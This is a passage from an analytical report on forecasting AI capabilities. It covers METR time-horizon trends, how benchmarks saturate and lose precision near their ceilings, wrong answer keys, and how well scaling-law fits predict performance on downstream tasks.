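| 10 years | −3.53 | 0.31 |

If growth is steady, the recent pace is the worse guide at every lead time, because a year of data is too noisy. It becomes the better guide at every lead time if growth drifts this much, and the two are equal when σ_g is about 0.05 doublings a quarter. Which one to use therefore depends on how much AI's growth rate drifts, and that is what the two sides disagree about.

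For ordinary technologies, the long-run pace gave better forecasts than the recent pace. When Farmer and Lafond lengthened their window of past data from 4 years to 16, the longest they show, forecasts kept improving about as much as they would if growth were steady. They add that an even longer window might be better.

METR's original paper found that AI growth in 2023–2025 was within 11% of the rate for 2019–2025, so extrapolating either trend would have given nearly the same forecast. By January 2026, the pace since 2024 was more than twice the pace since 2019. This suggests a large drift, though the recent pace is also more sensitive to how METR measures it. When METR changed its tasks, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, while the long-run figure, which still relied on old estimates for the earliest models, didn't change.

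The pace could also change temporarily. *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026), a LessWrong post, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. Developers produce reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The logic is presumably that developers can increase a small budget item very quickly, but not a large one.

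A temporary burst like this would give forecasts based on the recent pace a finite content horizon. If each quarter keeps 80% of the previous quarter's excess over the long-run pace, a forecaster who knows the current pace and extends it unchanged will beat the long-run pace for five quarters and do worse after that. If each quarter keeps 90%, the advantage lasts 13 quarters (our calculations). These limits are the closest counterpart in AI to the content horizon of a GDP forecast. They depend on how fast the burst fades, which nobody has measured, but not on its size or the amount of noise. A forecaster who knew how fast the burst was fading could do better by gradually lowering the forecast pace.

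### Seven years of data

METR's series runs from GPT-2 in February 2019 to Claude Mythos in May 2026, where Nguyen and Fithian say the chart ended. That span can be divided into about seven separate one-year windows, two three-year windows or one five-year window. A forecaster needs some of the early years to estimate the first trend, which leaves fewer windows for testing.

Making a forecast every quarter would give about 25 one-year forecasts, but neighboring forecasts would share nine of their twelve months, so the extra forecasts would add little independent evidence. Measuring every month instead of every quarter can improve estimates of the size of the shocks, but it adds almost no information about the long-run pace, because the average growth rate over a period depends only on its first and last values.

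Only three of the 15 leading models that Ge and colleagues took from METR's data came out before 2023, and none came out in 2021. Ten came out between May 2024 and November 2025, so a backtest on this series would mostly test how well forecasters could have predicted progress during the reasoning-model period.

Economists' tests need far more forecasts than this. In one of Breitung and Knüppel's simulations, most of the tests found the correct content horizon only about 60% of the time with 50 forecasts, and about 80% with 100. Collecting that many one-year forecasts without overlap would take 50 or 100 years.

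Farmer and Lafond had the same problem, since many of their series had only 15 or 20 yearly values. They solved it by dividing each technology's forecast errors by that technology's volatility and pooling the results. Researchers could try this with AI benchmarks, but the same new models raise scores on many benchmarks at once. By our calculation, if forecast errors on every pair of benchmarks had a correlation of 0.5, 59 benchmarks would contain about as much information as two independent ones. Costa calculates that the benchmark results and other measurements in his audit, most of them METR's, are as concentrated as if they came from 1.85 equally large sources.

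Nobody appears to have published a content horizon for AI benchmarks, and the shortage of data may be one reason. Ho and colleagues' backtest covers only one starting date, which isn't enough for an estimate. Costa doesn't attempt an estimate, but says that anyone who forecasts a date for an AI milestone should publish a backtest with its rules fixed in advance. Those rules would have to define how many months count as "recent" for the backtest to settle the strict question, because a forecaster who chose the window afterward could make the recent pace look much better than it was.

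## What the record of saturated benchmarks shows

Any backtest needs scores that separate better models from worse ones, and a saturated benchmark no longer provides them. People who trust AI trends say that a harder test would show the models still improving. Critics reply that a forecaster needs the harder test when making the forecast. How much saturation limits forecasting depends on how well scores near a benchmark's ceiling still separate models, and on how quickly someone can build a replacement.

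### How a high score loses precision

Percentages hide what happens near the ceiling, so it helps to measure ability in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. On a test of n questions, a score of p has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). A small change in p changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1−p)) times as much. Multiplying the two gives the standard error of the estimated ability:

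1/√(n·p(1−p))

The table applies this to a test with 500 questions (our calculations).

| Score | Wrong answers | Ability in log-odds | Standard error of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 50 | 2.2 | 0.15 |
| 98% | 10 | 3.9 | 0.32 |
| 99.8% | 1 | 6.2 | 1.0 |

Near the ceiling, the standard error of a model's error rate, as a fraction of that rate, is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of wrong answers. A model that makes one mistake in 500 questions could easily have made none or two. Scores on a leaderboard look more precise near the ceiling, because the standard error on a 500-question test shrinks from 2.2 percentage points at a score of 50% to 0.2 at 99.8%.

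Suppose, for illustration, that the best model's ability grows by 1 log-odds unit a year. If its score starts at 50%, a tester could be 95% confident of an improvement after about three months. If its score starts at 98%, reaching that confidence would take about 17 months (our calculations). Comparing the earlier and later models question by question would be faster, but questions that both get right would provide no evidence of improvement.

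Forecasts also become less reliable near saturation, because they depend on an estimate of the pace of progress. After a year of the same growth in ability, the tester who started at 50% would estimate the pace with a standard error of about 0.13. For the tester who started at 98%, the standard error would be about 0.6, too large to tell whether progress had stopped or doubled in speed.

The formula is symmetrical, so a score of 2% measures ability as imprecisely as a score of 98%. This is why a benchmark that no model can yet solve shows almost no trend.

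### Wrong answer keys

Wrong answer keys make this worse. Suppose 10 of the 500 keys are wrong, and a model loses the point whenever it answers one of those questions correctly. It then can't score above 98% without matching some of the wrong keys. If a model improves from answering 98% of questions correctly to 99.8%, its reported score rises only from 96.0% to 97.8%. The true gain is 2.3 log-odds units, but the reported gain is 0.6, which is too small to be statistically reliable (our calculations). More questions would reduce the noise but not this distortion, unless the new questions had better keys.

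An audit can partly correct for faulty tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% when OpenAI found that about 16% of its tasks had serious faults. If the leading model failed every faulty task, it solved about 97% of the sound ones, so the benchmark was much closer to saturation than the headline score suggested. But this correction is sensitive to the estimated share of faulty tasks. If only 12% were faulty, the model would have solved 92% of the sound ones, and the estimate of its ability would fall by about one log-odds unit (our calculations).

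MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, also has faulty questions. Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, estimated that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, including unclear wording and wrong answers. METR doesn't report the task length at which models succeed 99% of the time, partly because a few broken tasks in its own test set could change the result.

### A survey of 60 benchmarks

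*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott et al., 2022) gathered results from 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language. Many approached saturation quickly, and progress often came in unforeseen bursts. But the survey did not define saturation numerically or analyze its causes, and Akhtar and colleagues set out to do both.

One study found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. It kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring, current leaderboards and regular use, then added others to fill gaps, such as tests in several languages. Twenty-three researchers recorded 14 properties of each of the final 60 benchmarks, including its age, its size and who wrote the questions.

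Their index measures how closely the top five models' scores on a benchmark cluster. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which they count as high saturation, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9. The top five models were within 1.0 percentage point of each other on the mathematics test MATH-500, which had an index of 0.92. The top five models were 11.4 points apart on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult expert-written questions, which had an index of 0.22.

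The share of 29 in 60 is less reliable than it looks. The index measures how tightly the leading models' scores bunch together, not how close they are to the ceiling. LiveBench, for example, has an index of 0.99 although its leading models score only about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues suspect that progress there has stagnated. The share also depends on the index's settings. When the team used the top three models instead of five, or changed the weight given to the number of questions, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order, but only 18% to 48% stayed in the same one of the index's five bands.

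Saturation was only somewhat more common among older benchmarks. Of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, although age and size were the most consistent predictors when Akhtar and colleagues analyzed all the properties together. The figure for young benchmarks matters most to forecasters, because it means that a new test may have little useful life left by the time there are enough results to fit a trend. However, the survey is a snapshot, so it can't show how long each benchmark took to saturate.

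Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because the index treats the same gap between models as more meaningful on a larger test. Extra questions do make small differences easier to measure, but they delay saturation only for a limited time. By our calculation, a test needs nearly ten times as many questions to be as precise when the best model scores 99.8% as when it scores 98%.

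Several popular remedies made no clear difference:

- Keeping the questions private did not help, although only four of the benchmarks were private.
- Benchmarks with open-ended answers saturated about as often as multiple-choice ones.
- Varied wording did no better than questions built from templates.
- Tests in several languages were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

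Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues give the ARC-AGI puzzles as an example of an expert-written benchmark that had remained unsaturated. They also recommend refreshing questions regularly, but their own cases offer little support for this. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench both receive new questions, yet had high saturation index values.

### From launch to saturation

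The table shows how fast scores have risen on eight well-known benchmarks. Its last column converts each rise into log-odds units per year. We calculated these rates without adjusting for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests.

| Benchmark | Best score near launch | Later best score | Months between | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.9% (September 2020) | 86.4% (March 2023) | 30 | 0.8 |
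| MATH | 6.9% (March 2021) | 99.2% (April 2025) | 49 | 1.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.8% (November 2023) | 95.5% (February 2026) | 27 | 1.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% (August 2024) | 80.9% (February 2026) | 18 | 1.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | about 9% (January 2025) | about 38% (late 2025) | about 10 | 2.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | 95.8% (November 2026) | 18 | 4.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 23.3% (September 2025) | 80.3% (about May 2026) | 8 | 3.9 |
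| ARC-AGI-3 | under 1% (March 2026) | 79% standard, 100% adapted (November 2026) | 8 | at least 8.9 |

The MMLU scores come from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2020) and the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. Akhtar and colleagues list the launch score for GPQA Diamond and both MATH scores, the later of which is on a 500-question subset. Vals AI measured the later GPQA Diamond score, and OpenAI published the coding scores. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the launch score for the benchmark of the same name. We inferred that benchmark's later score from the standard error that Akhtar and colleagues report, so it is approximate.

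Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) and the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) report the early ARC results. Zvi Mowshowitz reports the November results in two posts, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026). On the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models but 70.3% with the standard setup. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup. Whether the benchmark is saturated therefore depends on both the model and the software around it.

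MATH took four years to reach its ceiling, GPQA Diamond a little over two, and ARC-AGI-2 a year and a half. SWE-bench Verified took a year and a half to come close to its practical limit. SWE-Bench Pro scores took eight months to exceed what its sound tasks alone can give. About 30% of its tasks are broken, so sound tasks can contribute only about 70%, and at least ten points of the 80.3% score must come from broken ones. The eight benchmarks considered here are famous ones rather than a random sample, and famous benchmarks attract the most effort from developers.

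MMLU, GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified started between 33% and 44%, a range in which a test measures current ability very precisely. But a starting score in that range does not indicate how fast scores will rise. They rose twice as fast on GPQA Diamond as on MMLU, and SWE-Bench Pro, which started close to that range, rose faster than all three. The launch scores for MATH, Humanity's Last Exam and the two ARC benchmarks showed mainly that models at the time failed. A score of 3% or less couldn't show whether success was six months or six years away.

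On the four benchmarks with a second score eight to twelve months after launch, the launch score was a very poor forecast of the later one. A forecast of no change would have missed by 42 points on SWE-bench Verified, 29 on Humanity's Last Exam, 57 on SWE-Bench Pro and at least 78 on ARC-AGI-3. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, had reached 74.9% by August 2025. Guessing 50% every time would have missed by 25, 12, 30 and 29 points, respectively. Measured against "no change", that constant guess has a forecast content of 0.79 (our calculations). This test is crude because it covers only four cases and we chose the 50% guess knowing the outcomes.

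The pace of progress on an older, similar benchmark was more useful, even though that benchmark was nearing its maximum score. In September 2025, a forecaster could have seen that SWE-bench Verified had gained 1.8 log-odds units over the previous year. Applying that pace to SWE-Bench Pro gives a forecast of 50% after eight months. The actual score was 80.3%, so the forecast was 30 points too low, about half the error of a "no change" forecast (our calculation).

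### Why METR's chart stopped in May 2026

METR's task time horizon also reached the limit of what it could reliably measure, despite its wide range of task lengths. On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. By September, it had not added Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

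Some models may be missing because of METR's workload. An evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks. METR runs each model six times on every task, for a total of about 1,000 runs, and people then check suspicious successes for cheating. METR also doesn't promise to cover every model, and it publishes a result only when it has an estimate it is confident in.

The larger problem was a lack of hard tasks. A METR employee's personal essay, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), puts Claude Opus 4.6's success rate above 80% and says that leading models could reliably do all but about a dozen of the tasks. Planned Obsolescence reports that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's task time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end would put Opus 4.6 barely ahead of Opus 4.5, and the upper end is more than twice as long as METR's longest task. At a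 doubling time of 131 days, the interval covers about 16 months of progress (our calculation).

METR never had many difficult tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that capping task lengths at eight hours lowers the estimates by only 10% to 15%, so the exact lengths of the longer tasks have little effect on the estimates.

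The hardest tasks could still show that one model was better than another. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview, and it solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. METR also saw it misread subtle instructions and, in an open-ended research task, focus on the wrong measures of success. But METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities, and said it would need more hard tasks to do so.

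A small number of tasks gives weak evidence even when a model passes them all. If a model solved all of a dozen independent tasks, a tester could be 95% confident only that it succeeds on more than about 78% of such tasks (our calculation). The result would set no upper limit on how well the model might do on longer tasks.

After that, METR relied more on other evidence. Its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 rested mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee (METR, 2026). METR ran only a few tests of its own. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a "substantial step" above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on information from Anthropic and on one task, a restricted version of an AI research contest called the NanoGPT Speedrun. A speed contest is harder to saturate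 because it has no score of 100%, but a single task can't show how broad an improvement is.

METR brought back its time horizon chart on November 20, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

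The chart's return is good evidence that saturation had hidden continued progress. But forecasters had gone 196 days without a new data point. In that time, the task time horizon would have grown 2.8-fold if it kept doubling every 131 days, or 4.6-fold if it doubled every 89 days (our calculations).

Longer tasks are also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two people complete each one would take 3,200 hours of skilled work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of task design. The work also takes time, so models may become able to saturate the new tasks before the tasks are ready. METR can save money by estimating how long people would take instead of timing them, but the estimates are less reliable.

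### What joining benchmarks can restore

The usual reply is that nobody should rely on one benchmark. Epoch AI's index, for example, puts the results of many tests on a common scale. This helps more if at least one of the tests is still hard.

Statisticians measure the information in a test as 1 divided by the squared standard error, and the information from independent tests adds up. Suppose a model scores 99.8% on an old 500-question test and 50% on a new one that measures the same ability equally sharply. The old test contributes about 1 unit of information and the new one 125. The combined standard error is 0.09, the same as for the new test alone. Combining the tests keeps the old results on the same scale, but the old test adds almost no precision.

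Adding more saturated tests helps very little without a harder one. By our calculations, ten tests on which a model scores 99.8% measure its ability about as precisely as one on which it scores 98%, and it would take 125 of them to match one on which it scores 50%. Even this assumes that every answer key is correct. If the model gets everything right, the results set a lower limit on its ability but no upper limit, however many tests it has taken.

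The new test also has to come out early enough that some models get informative scores on both tests. If every older model scores near zero on the new test and every newer one scores near 100% on the old test, nobody can tell how far apart the two groups are. Researchers can sometimes fix this later with a test of medium difficulty, if the older models can still be run.

A second benchmark can appear to restore lost information when it is measuring something else. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compared 34 models on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond, using mostly developer-reported scores. The five best coding models were 1.3 percentage points apart on SWE-bench Verified but 9.1 points apart on GPQA Diamond. Across all 34 models, each extra point on the coding test went with about half a point on the science test, so a coding gap of 1.3 points would predict a science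 gap of only 0.7 points (our calculation). Most of the 9.1-point gap must therefore reflect differences in scientific reasoning, or noise, and can't show which model is the better programmer.

The two tests are also only loosely related. Amin finds that predicting a model's GPQA score from its coding score gives a 95% interval of about 16 points either way. The extra separation may not last, because Amin's main data end in March 2026 and by September the best scores on Vals AI's GPQA Diamond table were also tightly bunched.

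Joint scores can also predict a measurement that nobody has made yet. On April 7, 2026, before METR had published a result for Claude Mythos, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) compared joint ability scores with METR's task time horizons for 19 models. For the 14 models trained to reason, the most recent kind, a line fit the two measures very closely (R² = 0.977) and predicted a time horizon of about 16 hours for Mythos. A month later, METR announced that its measurements were unreliable above 16 hours, so its tasks could not properly test a forecast at the edge of that range.

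Forecasts further beyond that edge are even harder to check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task time horizons calculated from Epoch AI's index with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the calculated values were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This gap is a reason not to treat a converted score as a measurement, though it doesn't prove that the index is wrong by that much, because the companies' research work is messier than METR's tasks. A joint scale can show that a new model is ahead of an old one on the available benchmarks, but converting its score to hours relies on a relationship that researchers measured only on shorter tasks.

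## Whether scaling fits predict task performance

The record of past frontier models is short, but a developer can produce new data for a scaling fit at any time by training more small models. If a curve fitted to their results predicted what a much larger model could do, saturated benchmarks would matter less. Forecasters disagree about how far such curves can be extrapolated. They measure this distance in multiples of training compute, so predicting a date requires converting it into months.

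### From compute to loss to task score

Researchers usually predict a large model's task performance in two steps. They first predict its loss from its compute, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. They then use smaller models to fit a second curve, usually S-shaped, that links loss to the task score. Many replace the general loss with a narrower one that measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answers to the benchmark's questions.

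The second step is weaker, partly because a small error in the loss can become a large error in the score. In a made-up example, a score rises from 20% to 80% as loss falls from 2.1 to 1.9. Near the middle of that range, a 1% error in the predicted loss moves the predicted score by about 7 points (our calculation). Scores can also be noisier than loss, because a benchmark may have only a few hundred questions, while loss is averaged over a huge amount of text.

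### The effect of wrong answers

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found a more specific cause in multiple-choice tests. They followed five model families through each stage of scoring on twelve benchmarks, including ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles.

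A language model gives a probability to everything it might write next, including the right answer. On ARC Challenge, the logarithm of that probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The next stage of scoring compares the right answer only with the listed wrong answers, and this reduced the share of questions with such a high correlation to about 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation with compute further.

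Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-choice question a probability of 40%. It gets the question right if it spreads the other 60% evenly, since each wrong answer then has only 20%, but it gets the question wrong if it puts all 60% on one wrong answer. A larger model can therefore give the right answer more probability than a smaller one did and still get the question wrong.

These shifts don't cancel out over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong answer to another matters only when one of them is close in probability to the right answer. The partial-credit measure that Schaeffer and colleagues tried didn't solve the problem either, since it also depends on the wrong answers. They suggest fitting a separate curve to every wrong answer. That may be hard, because models that gave the right answer the same probability could differ by several orders of magnitude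 in the probability they gave the wrong ones. Their explanation also covers only multiple-choice tests, so it doesn't apply to a programming benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, which has no list of wrong answers.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

A scaling fit is least useful when all the small models fail. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, where models score no better than chance up to some scale and then improve sharply. A year later, Schaeffer and two co-authors replied that the jumps might come from the choice of metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the question as contested.

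A model's score on long answers can appear to jump suddenly even when its accuracy on individual tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, improves steadily. If an answer has ten tokens and earns a point only when all ten are right, a model that gets each token right half the time will score 0.1%. At 80% per token it will score 11%, and at 95% it will score 60% (our calculations, treating the tokens as independent). A forecaster who could measure the token accuracy of small models would have some warning of the jump.

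Later work suggests that some jumps are real. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Du and colleagues' conclusion that abilities appear when loss reaches a tipping point, and that this tipping point remains under smoother metrics. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which models learned facts from invented biographies mixed into web text. Learning began abruptly at a certain model size, and the jump remained when the researchers measured loss.

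For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models on addition and tested them on longer sums than those in training. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. As models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The two groups remained when the researchers used a smooth measure based on loss.

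They found a similar split in a language model with half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. They reset its last layer 80 times and retrained it each time on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, the test of academic knowledge. When MMLU made up 5% of the mix, nearly every run scored close to zero. At 10%, some runs still scored near zero because they couldn't produce a valid choice, while others scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored at about the level of guessing or higher. A model three times as large succeeded consistently at 10%.

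If large models behave the same way, a forecast should give the probability that a training run produces an ability. Testing such a forecast would be very expensive because it takes many runs, and a developer may train its largest model only once. But the evidence so far comes from small models, and the split on MMLU largely reflected whether models had learned the answer format.

### How many tasks scale predictably

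*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examines how common irregular cases are, using 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues that had reported that models improve reliably with scale. It checks whether each task's score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. The score did so on 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

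Small changes in setup could change the result. To compare models trained on different data, researchers must measure their loss on the same text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the two groups of models followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When loss was measured on computer code, training on C4 looked much better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching from C4 to code reversed which training data looked better.

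Of the ten tasks that appeared in both Gadre's study and another project, three showed different trends in the two. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one project but followed a clean curve in the other, which used more answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one project, but only because the models there were too similar in loss.

Like BoolQ, some of the other 28 tasks might show a trend over a wider range of models, so the 39% is not necessarily the share of abilities that anyone could ever predict. The figure also comes from one study's tasks, and Lourie and colleagues say that better methods may overcome the difficulties.

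Average scores across many tasks are easier to predict than scores on individual tasks. In 2024 David Owen related training compute to scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that Owen could predict the combined score but not the scores on individual tasks. Predicting a combined score is more useful for forecasting general progress than one dangerous skill.

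### Fitting scores directly

The most direct reply to Lourie and colleagues comes from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss and fit the score to compute:

−log Q = A/C^α

Here Q is the score as a fraction, corrected for guessing, C is compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. If α were 0.2 (a made-up value), a model that scored 50% would score about 65% with ten times the compute and 76% with a hundred times (our calculation).

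Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to training runs of up to 6×10²¹ FLOP and tested it on runs up to 6.7 times larger. Its average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 points on science questions to 5.6 on school mathematics. In a separate comparison, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, while the two-step methods had average errors of 4.4 to 4.7. They attribute the difference to the second step enlarging errors from the first.

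This is strong evidence that scores can be predictable, but the conditions were favorable. The study used one training method, and when models were trained on web text alone, their scores on code and mathematics fell to chance level. The study also fitted its formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing, which leaves out runs where an ability had not yet appeared. By our calculation, its largest runs used less than 1/10,000 of the compute used for Grok 4.

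*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the usual S-curves with a more flexible model, a neural network trained on the records of open-source training runs. The network's average error in predicting scores on 66 tasks was 1.99%, which is 44% lower than that of the S-curves. But according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), nobody had tested earlier methods of this kind on hard reasoning benchmarks, such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming, which are closer to what people want to forecast.

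Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, are more optimistic about the first step. Small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. When the researchers tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling curve. When they tried 256, a curve fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters predicted the loss of a model with 268 million. At larger sizes, predictions from curves fitted to different samples of runs diverged, because the curves gave different estimates of the loss that would remain however large the model became. Lourie still regards fits to task scores as unreliable. *Small-Scale Experiments* recommends comparing two designs by their loss, provided that both use the same training data.

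### Turning compute into months

If a fit holds up to r times the compute of the largest model behind it, and frontier compute grows by a factor of g each year, the frontier will leave the fitted range after

12 × ln r / ln g months

A fit that extrapolates to ten times more compute covers about 20 months if compute grows fourfold a year, and 17 months at the fivefold rate that Epoch AI reports. It would cover 30 months if compute doubled every nine months, an older estimate that Pimpale and colleagues cite.

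Better algorithms shorten this time because a later model can do more with the same compute. For illustration, we assume in the last column of the table that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which makes a year's progress equivalent to fifteenfold growth in compute. We calculated the months ourselves.

| Fit | What it predicted | Reach in compute | Months at fivefold growth | Months if algorithms also improve |
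|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | scores on 12 benchmarks | 6.7 times | 14 | 8 |
| *Small-Scale Experiments* | loss | about 64 times | 31 | 18 |
| Delphi | loss | 300 times | 43 | 25 |
| GPT-4 | success on programming problems | 1,000 times | 52 | 31 |

The figure of 64 assumes that training data grows in proportion to model size. The last row is OpenAI's prediction of average performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, but Krajewski and colleagues note that success on a single problem sometimes fell as models grew.

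These figures show when frontier models would outgrow the tested range, and they still assume that developers keep the same training method.

A short reach also limits who can use a fit. With a reach of 6.7, a forecaster needs models trained with at least a seventh of the next frontier model's compute. Few organizations outside the leading developers can train such models.

### What training compute leaves out

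Costa found that most developers of closed models no longer disclose training compute, so outsiders often can't place a frontier model on the curve. When developers do disclose it, the figure usually covers only the main training run and leaves out later training, for example to follow instructions or to reason at length.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of open-weight models to estimate the score that 98% of finished models stay below for each amount of compute in the main training run. They then checked whether this boundary still held for models released in the next period, usually a quarter. It held on four of six benchmarks, where the share of new models below it stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On hard mathematics problems, the boundary kept rising.

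This is one of the few tests with a real lead time and a naive forecast, which was a single boundary that ignored compute. Using compute reduced the average penalty for errors on the next period's models by 21% (our calculation from Zhang and colleagues' results). This gain resembles forecast content, although the penalty isn't squared error. It applies to a lead time of about three months, and they tested only amounts of compute that the earlier models had already covered.

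In mathematics, the estimated boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates in the data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of the rise may come from training small models on more text, which uses more compute. But models that had completed only the main training run were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro and far below it in mathematics, so later training probably explains much of the difference.

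The software around a model also affects its score. Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple set of tools, and it solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified. The best public system known to use the same model solved 62.2%. In log-odds, that gap equals about ten months of progress at the benchmark's average pace (our calculation), even though training compute was the same.

Models can also improve by working longer on each problem. Krajewski and colleagues modeled a simple version of this with a formula that predicts success on programming problems from training compute and the number of attempts. Its predictions for larger runs and more attempts were off by 2.8 points on average. A forecaster could do something similar for reasoning models, but would need to know how much computation future users will be willing to pay for.

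### Forecasts tested on later models

One way to avoid these problems is to predict a model's performance on a hard task from its scores on easier ones. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) combined the benchmark scores of 77 public models into three general abilities, which accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores. Within a family of models, the main ability rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. Families differed in how much ability they gained from the same compute, so compute alone predicted ability poorly across families.

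Ruan and colleagues fitted S-curves to the scores of weaker models and tested them on stronger ones. The curves accurately predicted performance on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, even when the weaker models scored only slightly above chance. They also predicted GPT-4's scores on agent benchmarks from the results of much weaker models. They published their formulas in May 2024 and found about four months later that the predictions held for 20 newer models.

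That is good evidence against the idea that sudden abilities are always unpredictable. But the method requires the new model's scores on the easier benchmarks, so the model must already exist. A developer can then estimate how the model will do on tests that haven't been run yet. Forecasting how next year's models will perform also requires forecasting their general ability.

Pimpale and colleagues added that step. They predicted the score from either training compute or release date, directly or through one of two measures of general ability. One measure combined benchmark scores, much as Ruan and colleagues did. The other was a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They backtested the six resulting methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups and tested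 it on the best models in the next one. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points.

| Starting point | Straight to the score | Through the Arena rating | Through combined benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The two most accurate forecasting methods started from a model's release date. The date reflects both growth in compute and better ways of building models, though it has no effect on the model itself. The test included few frontier models, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

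The forecasts made in early 2025 used the second-best method, which predicts a model's Arena rating from its release date and then its score from that rating, because more models had ratings. There were separate forecasts for simple agents and for agents whose builders had worked to get the best results.

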